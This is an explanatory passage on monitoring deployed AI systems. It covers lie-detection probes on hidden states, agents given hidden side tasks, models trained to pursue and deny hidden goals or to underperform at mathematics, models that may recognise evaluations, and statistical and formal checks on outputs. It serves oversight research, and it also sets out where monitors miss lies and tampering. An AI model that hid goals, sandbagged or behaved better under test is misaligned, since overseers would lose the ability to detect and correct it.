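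Training may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning R is informative about its output Y. The measure is mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90% probability, 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less informative. In models they had not altered in this way, it improved predictions of unsafe responses.

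But a model's reasoning can predict its answer without showing whether the model believes it. For example, "The limit is $2,000 and she earns $2,100, so she cannot apply" predicts the assistant's answer. If the assistant has made an honest error, this text may also accurately describe how it reached that answer. A monitor that reads the text would find a valid argument and no sign that its premise is false.

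### How a probe works

A monitor can also read the model's hidden states directly. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

To train the probe, researchers run the model on statements labelled as believed or disbelieved and record h for each one. They then adjust w and b, without changing the model, until p is high for the disbelieved statements and low for the others. For example, suppose h has only two numbers and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then p is 88% for a state of (1.5, 0.5) and 18% for a state of (0.2, 1.4).

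A probe's training labels determine what it learns to detect. The cross-model probes described earlier were trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so they look for errors of any kind. A lie detector needs labels for what the model believes, which are much harder to get.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its examples of falsehoods from conversations that contain the evidence against them. If a tool has just returned "file not found" and the model says it found the file, the researchers assume that the model disbelieves its own statement. They call this a contextual falsehood. An introspective falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, cannot be identified from the conversation alone.

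Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, half of which contain falsehoods. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or false reply added. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They trained four kinds of probe, ranging from linear probes to an "axial" probe, a small neural network that combines information across many tokens and layers.

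### Probes on agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that used tools to carry out tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for an inserted reply of "yes" with its score for "no".

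The main baselines were language models that read the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The table gives the best AUROC of each type of monitor.

| Test | Probe | Text monitor without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios, 700 runs) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 main tasks, 3,140 runs) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences look small because AUROC covers every threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as a text monitor. The probes also cost much less to run. Detection kept improving as training data increased, up to the full dataset, and the probes generally worked better on larger models.

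The comparison has limits. The agent's hidden states can reflect its system prompt, which the text monitors did not receive. Some commercial models did worse as text monitors because their providers blocked many requests. The researchers also set each detection threshold on the test data, so an operator should expect somewhat different rates.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step can also be too high for long tasks. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent that takes 50 steps has a 39% chance of triggering at least one. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to using probes in practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, two more stages of automated investigation, and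 then people.

### The same denial from two models

The most direct test of whether a probe can separate identical outputs used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained one to have this goal, so its denials were false, while the other's were true. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

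Hollinsworth and colleagues got more mixed results in other tests, which used eight versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.

Self-assessment, a much simpler method, did about as well as the axial probe. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The hidden-goal tests therefore show that these models contain information about the falsehood, but not that a probe is needed to extract it.

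One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it did not have the goal of promoting the provider. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe correctly did not flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free version would not have found the goal.

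They give a similar explanation for the mathematics model. The probe's AUROC on this model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model had not represented the goal before. But a low score could also mean that the probe missed a lie. To decide between these explanations, researchers need a way to establish what the model believes without relying on the probe.

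### Establishing what a model believes

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to measure a lie detector's accuracy, which are cases where they know the model is lying and cases where they know it is honest. Most of the available examples of lying are staged, and a staged example can fail to be a lie in at least three ways.

- Reflex: researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned only a response to the name, without representing the answers as false or trying to mislead anyone.
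- Role-play: one test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- Changed belief: when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it abandon the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the false claim was honest.

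Researchers can distinguish some of these cases by changing the situation and observing what the model does. A dog that whines at the door to be let into the garden may have learned only that whining works. If it stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it may be responding to what the owner believes. Such experiments are harder with language models because both their goals and their beliefs are uncertain, and changing the prompt can alter either. An animal's goals are fairly predictable, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs.

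Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model represents as false, instead of looking for deceptive intent. Researchers using this approach don't need to identify the model's goals, but they still have to determine which statements it represents as true. It also remains unclear whether a line spoken in a role-play should count as a falsehood.

Researchers can also take the labels from a model's written reasoning, where it may state that it intends to lie. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. However, a detector tested only on these cases may have learned to recognise talk of lying, and would then miss lies that the model does not write about.

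In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead trained models to lie and checked that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. They also found wrong labels in one existing test, which supports the objection. Probes did badly in their hidden-goal tests, but Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same models with more training data and more complex probes. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the probes, and does not show that the models lacked the information.

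Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes in a less artificial setting, without telling the models to lie. They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models are known to make false statements. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But another model labelled the answers, judging whether each was false, not whether the model that gave it believed it.

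The strongest reply is that the probes, trained mainly on simple, artificial falsehoods, still worked on agents, hidden goals and political questions. Smith and colleagues accept that such generalisation is possible, and object only that nobody can yet test whether it extends to spontaneous strategic deception. The new results come closer to such a test but do not provide one, because the agents were told to pursue the side tasks and researchers had trained the hidden goals into the models.

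Generalisation also requires lies to have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a huge table of stored responses. Some responses might be lies by any outside standard, but no pattern in the table would distinguish them. Real language models are not lookup tables, and the results of *Telling FIBS* suggest that many falsehoods do share a pattern, though whether all of them do is an empirical question.

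### Anomaly detection on internal states

Anomaly detection does not need labelled lies. In the vault example, an operator could record the predictor's internal states in cases where somebody had opened the vault and confirmed the diamond was there. When the camera later showed a diamond, a monitor would measure how far the new states were from the recorded ones. A large distance would suggest that the predictor had predicted a diamond on camera for a different reason, such as a doctored camera.

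This method targets measurement tampering, in which a system makes a measurement look right without producing the outcome the measurement is supposed to track. The operator can use it without knowing in advance how the tampering works or what the model believes.

But an unusual reason can be harmless. A new lamp in the vault might also change the predictor's internal states. Suppose tampering occurs in one case in 1,000, and the monitor detects 90% of it and raises false alarms in 1% of other cases. In 100,000 cases, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

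The method can also miss tampering if the internal states resemble those in the recorded cases, just as the features of dogs resembled those of cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If the recorded cases include thefts that nobody noticed, the monitor will treat the states that accompany a theft as normal.

### Errors that the model believes

A probe that detects what the model represents as false cannot catch an error that the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong about an event because its training data end too early. They do not expect a detector of statements the model knows to be false to find such an error.

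The benefits office's error is usually of this kind. If the assistant has never received the new limit, its hidden states are the same whether or not the law changed, so reading them cannot reveal the error. Even a perfect direct translator would report that the assistant represents the limit as $2,000.

The case is less clear if the model learned the right limit in training but its search returns an outdated page, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. If the model repeats the old limit while still representing it as false, a probe could raise an alarm. But if the page has changed what the model represents as true, as the prompt about Qwen seems to have done with Gemini, the model is making an honest error that the probe would not detect.

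## Estimating the error rate from labelled samples and outcomes

A caseworker who looks up the law can see that the assistant's $2,000 limit is out of date. But at five minutes per answer, checking all 10,000 daily answers would take 833 hours. The office can instead check a sample and estimate how often the assistant is wrong.

### Why the sample must be random

In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of being checked, so the share of wrong answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all answers. Checking only the answers that a monitor has flagged would miss the outdated ones, because they don't trigger the monitor.

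Complaints are also a poor sample. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong in June, and users complain about 5% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. In July the outdated limit adds 400 wrong answers a day, but users believe them and do not complain.

| Per day | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 600 |
| Complaints about wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Complaints about right answers | 98 | 94 |
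| Share of complaints that concern a wrong answer | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Expected share of wrong answers in a random sample | 2% | 6% |

The office should still investigate complaints, since they are more likely than other cases to involve an error, but it has to keep them out of the estimate.

### How many answers to check

Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the rate the office wants to detect, here 2% and 6%. The approximate number of checks is

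n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants come from the normal distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645, and for a detection rate of 90%, z_β is 1.282. This gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 1.282 × 0.237) / 0.04]² ≈ 179.

The number of checks needed would be about the same if the assistant answered a million questions a day. It depends much more on the size of the rise in the error rate. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 2,000 checks.

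NIST's *Sample sizes required* explains that formulas of this kind replace the exact binomial distribution with a normal one. The approximation is slightly off when errors are few. With 180 checks and an alarm at seven or more errors, the exact false-alarm rate is 7% and the detection rate is 92%. With 200 checks and an alarm at eight or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% and the detection rate is still 92%. One person needs about 17 hours to do 200 checks.

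The sample also helps to find the cause. The office should expect about 12 wrong answers among 200, and about eight of those would give the old income limit.

### Rare failures

Suppose the office checks n answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 180 checks without an error, the office can rule out error rates above about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

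To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 checks without an error, or 2,500 hours of work. If it finds one error, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of checks, and it needs about 47,000 checks. Random checks are a practical way to detect a common failure but a slow way to show that a rare one is absent. If one wrong answer in 10,000 from an assistant could cause a death, the office would need another kind of evidence.

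### When the labels are wrong

These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. If the true error rate is e, and reviewers miss a share m of wrong answers and reject a share w of right ones, they report an error rate of

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)w.

Suppose reviewers miss 20% of errors (m) and wrongly reject 3% of right answers (w). A rise in the true error rate from 2% to 6% then looks like a rise from 4.5% to 7.6%, and detecting it takes about 490 checks instead of 179. Rare failures are even harder to detect, because these reviewers would wrongly reject about 900 of 30,000 right answers. A second review of every rejected answer would remove most of these mistakes, but it would not recover the errors that the first reviewer missed.

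Human reviewers often disagree when the task calls for judgment. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Some of that disagreement probably came from differences in taste, and reviewers should agree more often on a factual check such as an income limit. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that repeating such a study becomes harder once the organisation loses access to its experts.

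Labels described as ground truth may also come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. Cost is one reason to use a model. In one experiment described below, a verdict from a strong AI judge cost about $0.0016, far less than five minutes of a caseworker's time.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random labelling mistakes, but not of mistakes the labellers share with the system. If the caseworkers who label the answers use a handbook that still gives the outdated $2,000 limit, they will approve every answer that repeats it, whether they check 180 answers or 18,000. Detecting these errors requires labels from a source that is independent of whatever caused them.

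### Sampling by topic

The office can use its labels more efficiently by dividing answers into groups, called strata, and sampling each one. Suppose questions about income limits are 4% of the total. A random sample of 200 contains only about eight of them. If the office instead checks 50 answers about income limits and 50 others, it might find 45 errors in the first group and one in the second. It then has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

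0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 2% = 5.5%.

Without the weights, the estimate would be 46%.

The monitor tested in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used a cheap AI judge on every item and took its labels from a stronger judge that checked a sample. When quality fell slightly in one topic, in a way the cheap judge could not recognise, a test on the pooled data never detected the decline, even with 30% of items sampled. Separate tests for each topic did detect it at the same sampling rates.

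Running more tests requires stricter thresholds, as with several anomaly scores. Grouping also helps only if the failure is concentrated in some groups. Sorting questions by length would spread the outdated answers across all groups and help little.

### Combining labels with an AI judge

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap verdicts with a few trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from an older technique in survey sampling. Let f be 1 if an AI judge marks an answer as wrong and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for a caseworker. With N answers that only the judge has checked and n that both have checked, the estimated error rate is

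(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first term is the error rate according to the judge, and the second corrects for the judge's bias. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, if the labels are right and the labelled answers are a random sample from the same period.

The benefits office example shows why the period matters. Suppose the office's judge catches 80% of ordinary errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The judge reads the same outdated page as the assistant, so it treats the old limit as correct. The table gives the results the office should expect on average.

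| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate according to the judge | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Correction from that month's labels | −4.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Estimated error rate | 2% | 6% |

The judge flags 650 answers a day in both months, so the office can detect the failure only from the new labels. If it reused the June correction in July to save effort, it would again estimate 2%.

The more closely the judge's verdicts track the truth, the more labels it saves. As a rule of thumb, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) suggest in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the number of labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. By their formulas, a judge that had the new statute and caught 80% of all errors would save about 37%, so 126 labels with it would be as informative as 200 without it. The judge with the outdated page would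 save only 6%.

To get these savings, the office has to give the judge's verdicts the right weight, λ:

estimate = (labelled error rate) + λ × (share flagged among the other answers − share flagged among labelled answers).

The earlier formula is the special case λ = 1. With that weight, the better judge would make the estimate slightly less precise than the labels alone, and the judge with the outdated page would increase the estimate's variance by 58%. The best weight for the better judge is about 0.49.

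Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. In their experiments, the reduction was larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An operator who already uses the best available model should therefore not expect a judge to replace most human checks.

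A judge can agree with people at a high rate and still not be useful. If 6% of the assistant's answers are wrong, a judge that approves every answer agrees with a perfect reviewer 94% of the time but finds no errors.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues used the method to monitor a small Qwen model that answered questions (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, 2026). At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 labelled by another language model. The researchers introduced harder questions after step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

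The gain is modest, and the default limit on false alarms in these experiments was high, at 25%. The monitor also tracks the average error rate since the start, so a long good record delays the alarm. If an assistant's error rate rises from 2% to 6% after 1,000 answers, its overall average doesn't reach 3% until about 333 answers later.

### Checking every day

The sample-size formula assumes that the office collects all 180 labels and then tests once. If it instead tests after every label and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. *ACTIS* (2026) notes that this chance approaches 100% as testing continues. In Li's experiments, repeating a test at the 5% level on a rolling window after each new observation raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

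The betting method described earlier for anomaly scores also works on labelled answers. The office starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.06/0.02 = 3 for each wrong answer and by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, for each right one. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. At an error rate of 2%, the bet is fair, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the error rate is 6% from the first check, the alarm comes after about 130 checks on average, though some runs take much longer. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) notes that sequential tests are usually less likely to detect a real effect at the planned sample size than a test designed for that size. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that this loss comes from how people have built sequential tests and is not inherent in them.

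The bet also has to suit the failure it is meant to detect. This bet tends to grow only if the error rate exceeds about 3.7%, so the office would need a second one to detect a lasting rise to 3%.

A developer who updates a model has a harder decision, because the update may have improved accuracy, reduced it, or left it about the same. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) addresses this case with tests that stay valid even when the results are checked continually. It uses the judge to correct the estimate and to choose which answers people should label.

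### Labels that arrive late

The benefits office can get a label in five minutes by looking up the law, but many operators have to wait for an event to get one. The table draws partly on the delays that Solozobov collected.

| Decision | Source of the label | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a card payment | Customer reports a theft | Days to weeks |
| Approve a loan | Borrower repays or defaults | Months or longer |
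| Assess an insurance claim | Outcome of the claim | Months to years |
| Predict a patient's outcome | Later medical records | Up to months or years |

A bank that counts a loan as bad after 90 days without payment cannot record a default in the first three months. Payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Banks also need time to test and approve a replacement model, so it can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem.

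If labels arrive 60 days after each decision and show few errors, the bank can conclude that its model worked well two months ago. To conclude that it works well now, the bank has to assume that nothing relevant has changed since.

Early labels allow a more recent estimate. Suppose customers normally report 40% of thefts within a week. If they have reported 12 thefts among last week's payments, the bank can estimate a total of 12/0.4 = 30. But this assumes that customers report thefts as quickly as before. If thieves switch to small purchases that customers take longer to notice, customers may report only 20% within a week, and the true number would be 60.

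Without such an assumption, the bank can only give a range for the final default rate. If 20 of 1,000 loans have defaulted, 300 have been repaid and 680 are still open, the rate will be between 2% and 70%.

Even with complete outcomes, a rise in defaults may not mean that the model ranks borrowers less well, because more borrowers default in a recession. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests whether they occurred among the loans that the model rated as risky. A bank that uses this test avoids alarms caused by a general rise in defaults, but it needs a separate check on whether the predicted risks are too low overall.

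### Questions with known answers

Operators can avoid the delay by inserting cases with known answers into live traffic. The office's lawyers could write 20 questions with correct answers and update the answers whenever the law changes. On 1 July, the assistant would fail the question about the income limit the first time it came up.

This detects errors only on the topics the lawyers thought to include. To estimate the error rate for all questions, the office also needs the assistant to treat the test questions like real ones. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 6% of real questions but recognises half the test questions as tests and gets only 1% of those wrong. The test would then show an error rate of 3.5%.

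The assistant could realistically detect test questions and answer them better than real ones. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when people were evaluating them, and cite warnings that a system could behave better when it detects monitoring. The office can reduce the risk by copying the wording and timing of real questions. It can also compare the test results with those from randomly chosen real answers, which the assistant had no reason to treat as a test.

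Known answers can also reveal changes in an AI judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that a judge's absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes. A fall in scores can therefore come from a worse product or a stricter judge. To tell which, Li regularly has the current judge score a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a new gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

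Li tested this with two real changes to the judge. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, which also triggered the main alarm, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

However, the human labels on these old items can become outdated. Suppose people marked an answer giving the $2,000 limit as correct in June. A judge that still accepted the answer in July would match the human label and raise no alarm. A judge given the new statute would reject the answer, and the method would correctly report that the judge had changed, but the change would have made the judge more accurate.

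### Comparison with cases handled without the system

Some labels never arrive, because the system's decision prevents the event that would supply them. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The hospital in the radiotherapy example had the same problem with the patients it stopped treating.

A randomised comparison supplies the missing outcomes. The operator randomly assigns some cases to the system, handles the rest without it, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Changes in other treatments or in the mix of patients affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from using the system.

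In the radiotherapy example, overall survival was 60% when the hospital treated everyone and 50% when it followed the model. With the same error rates as before, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 8.57 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 420.

Doctors who see the model's predictions for some patients may treat their other patients differently. Assigning whole teams instead of individual patients reduces this problem, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended randomising caregivers for similar studies. But patients treated by the same team tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. If each team has 20 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, the required number of patients rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 820 per group.

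The ethical objection that one group gets worse care is strong when good evidence already shows which option is better. It is much weaker when nobody knows, because a hospital that uses the model for everyone exposes all its patients to the same uncertainty and learns less. In the radiotherapy case, however, using the model means withholding an established treatment, so doctors would need a good reason to expect that some patients are better off without it. They would also need patients' consent where the law or research ethics requires it, and a sequential test that lets them stop as soon as harm is clear.

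The money and staff time needed vary widely. If a bank approves 200 randomly chosen loans of $1,000 that its model would have refused, and a fifth of the borrowers repay nothing, it loses $40,000 before interest. The benefits office could send 1% of its questions to caseworkers, who would spend about eight hours a day on them in total, and compare how many eligible people in each group go on to apply. Approval can take longer than the work itself. One workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that an organisation can take months to approve even studies exempt from full review.

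## Verifying a single output

If 6% of the benefits office's answers are wrong, the woman who asked about her income still can't tell whether hers is wrong. Somebody has to verify the answer she received. Verification here means a check whose result depends on whether the claim is true, not on how reliable its producer is.

If an assistant claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, multiplying the two numbers shows whether the claim is correct, regardless of its source. Asking another model gives only a second opinion, because both models may make the same mistake.

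### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect software behaviour. Testers often don't have one, which is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. Without a specification or anything else to compare the output with, a tester has to judge each case by hand, which takes a lot of work.

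Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they used. Of these, 317 used formal specifications, 245 derived an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 used implicit oracles, which detect obvious faults such as crashes. The other 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle.

Many runtime monitors resemble the weaker kinds. Counting failed calls is an implicit oracle, and comparing new answers with June's is a derived one.

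### Formal proof

The strongest check on a single output is a formal proof, which is available mainly in mathematics and parts of computer science. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

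On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second, a person would need more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
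2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in the proof with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes.

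A formal check exposes any invalid step, however plausible it looks to a reader, but it doesn't show whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

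Someone would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If somebody tried to repair the false statement by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no natural numbers would qualify. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Real proofs can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would be wrong in these cases.

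This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because other people had written the statement before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Newer subjects don't have this advantage. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

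### Recomputation and execution

If a claim follows from known inputs, a monitor can check it by deriving it again with a different method. Suppose a user earns $485 a week, and an AI assistant multiplies this by four and tells her that her monthly income is $1,940. A short program that multiplies by 52 and divides by 12 gives $2,102, which exposes the error. The program cannot verify that she earns $485 or that the law defines monthly income this way. It would also miss the error if its programmer had assumed four weeks in a month.

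Software can be tested by running it. A single wrong result proves that a program is faulty, but a program can return a thousand right results and still fail on another input. Verifying one output can be much easier than verifying the program that produced it. A sorted list, for example, is correct if every item is at least as large as the one before it and the list contains the same items as the original. Passing this check proves that the list is sorted correctly, even if the program fails on other lists.

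### Comparison with a source

Most of an assistant's claims about laws, events or research can be checked only against a document. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source is real, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's purpose, including whether it is current.

Models do fairly well at citing pages that exist, although *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated. They do much worse at citing pages that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions that required searching the web. A program matched each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether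 the page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

More searching reduced the share of claims that were supported. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The method probably overstates the problem somewhat. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. An earlier benchmark, which used different systems and rules, found that between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims. Even at 94%, there are too many errors for a reader to trust a citation without opening it.

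A claim can also be stronger than its sources justify, even when they contain a passage that supports it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested for this in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, using one AI agent to search the cited documents for support and another to search them for limits and contrary evidence. A model then scored each claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the dataset, 25% to 27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A check that looks only for a supporting passage would miss many of these claims.

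The benefits office's answer passes on the first two questions but fails on the third because the office's page is out of date. Checking the answer against an old copy of the statute would not reveal the error.

### Independent measurement

Documents alone can't verify a claim about the physical world. Someone has to take a measurement with an instrument that the AI system neither controls nor reads from. Suppose a system runs a vaccine refrigerator and reports 4 °C, but its sensor has been stuck since last week. A pharmacist puts a separate thermometer inside and finds that the temperature is 11 °C. The same check would expose a system that had tampered with its own sensor.

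Small disagreements are harder to interpret. If each thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 °C. Two working thermometers will differ by more than 0.83 °C about 5% of the time, so the pharmacist can't use one reading to verify a claim about tenths of a degree. The reading also covers only one place and time. If the factory calibrated both thermometers against the same faulty standard, both may show the same wrong temperature.

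### Relations between outputs

Even if nobody can establish the right answer to a question, it may be clear how the answers to two questions should relate. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. Comparing its answer with every other route may be impractical, but the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A, so if the program gives different lengths, at least one is wrong.

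The benefits office could ask its assistant about an income of $2,100 a month and then about $25,200 a year, which is the same income. Different answers would expose an error in the arithmetic. But an assistant using the outdated income limit would give the same wrong answer to both. Metamorphic testing misses every error that preserves the relation being tested. For example, a sine program that returns 0 for every input passes a test of the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x).

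Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens. They ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, including GPT-4, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". They already had the right answers to the original questions, so they could compare the two kinds of check. The shares are rounded.

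| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 37% of cases, but the relation still held in 27% of all cases, so the tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. In another 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the tests found a fault, probably because the answer to the altered question was wrong. When the researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. A common cause of the false alarms was an alteration that changed the question's meaning.

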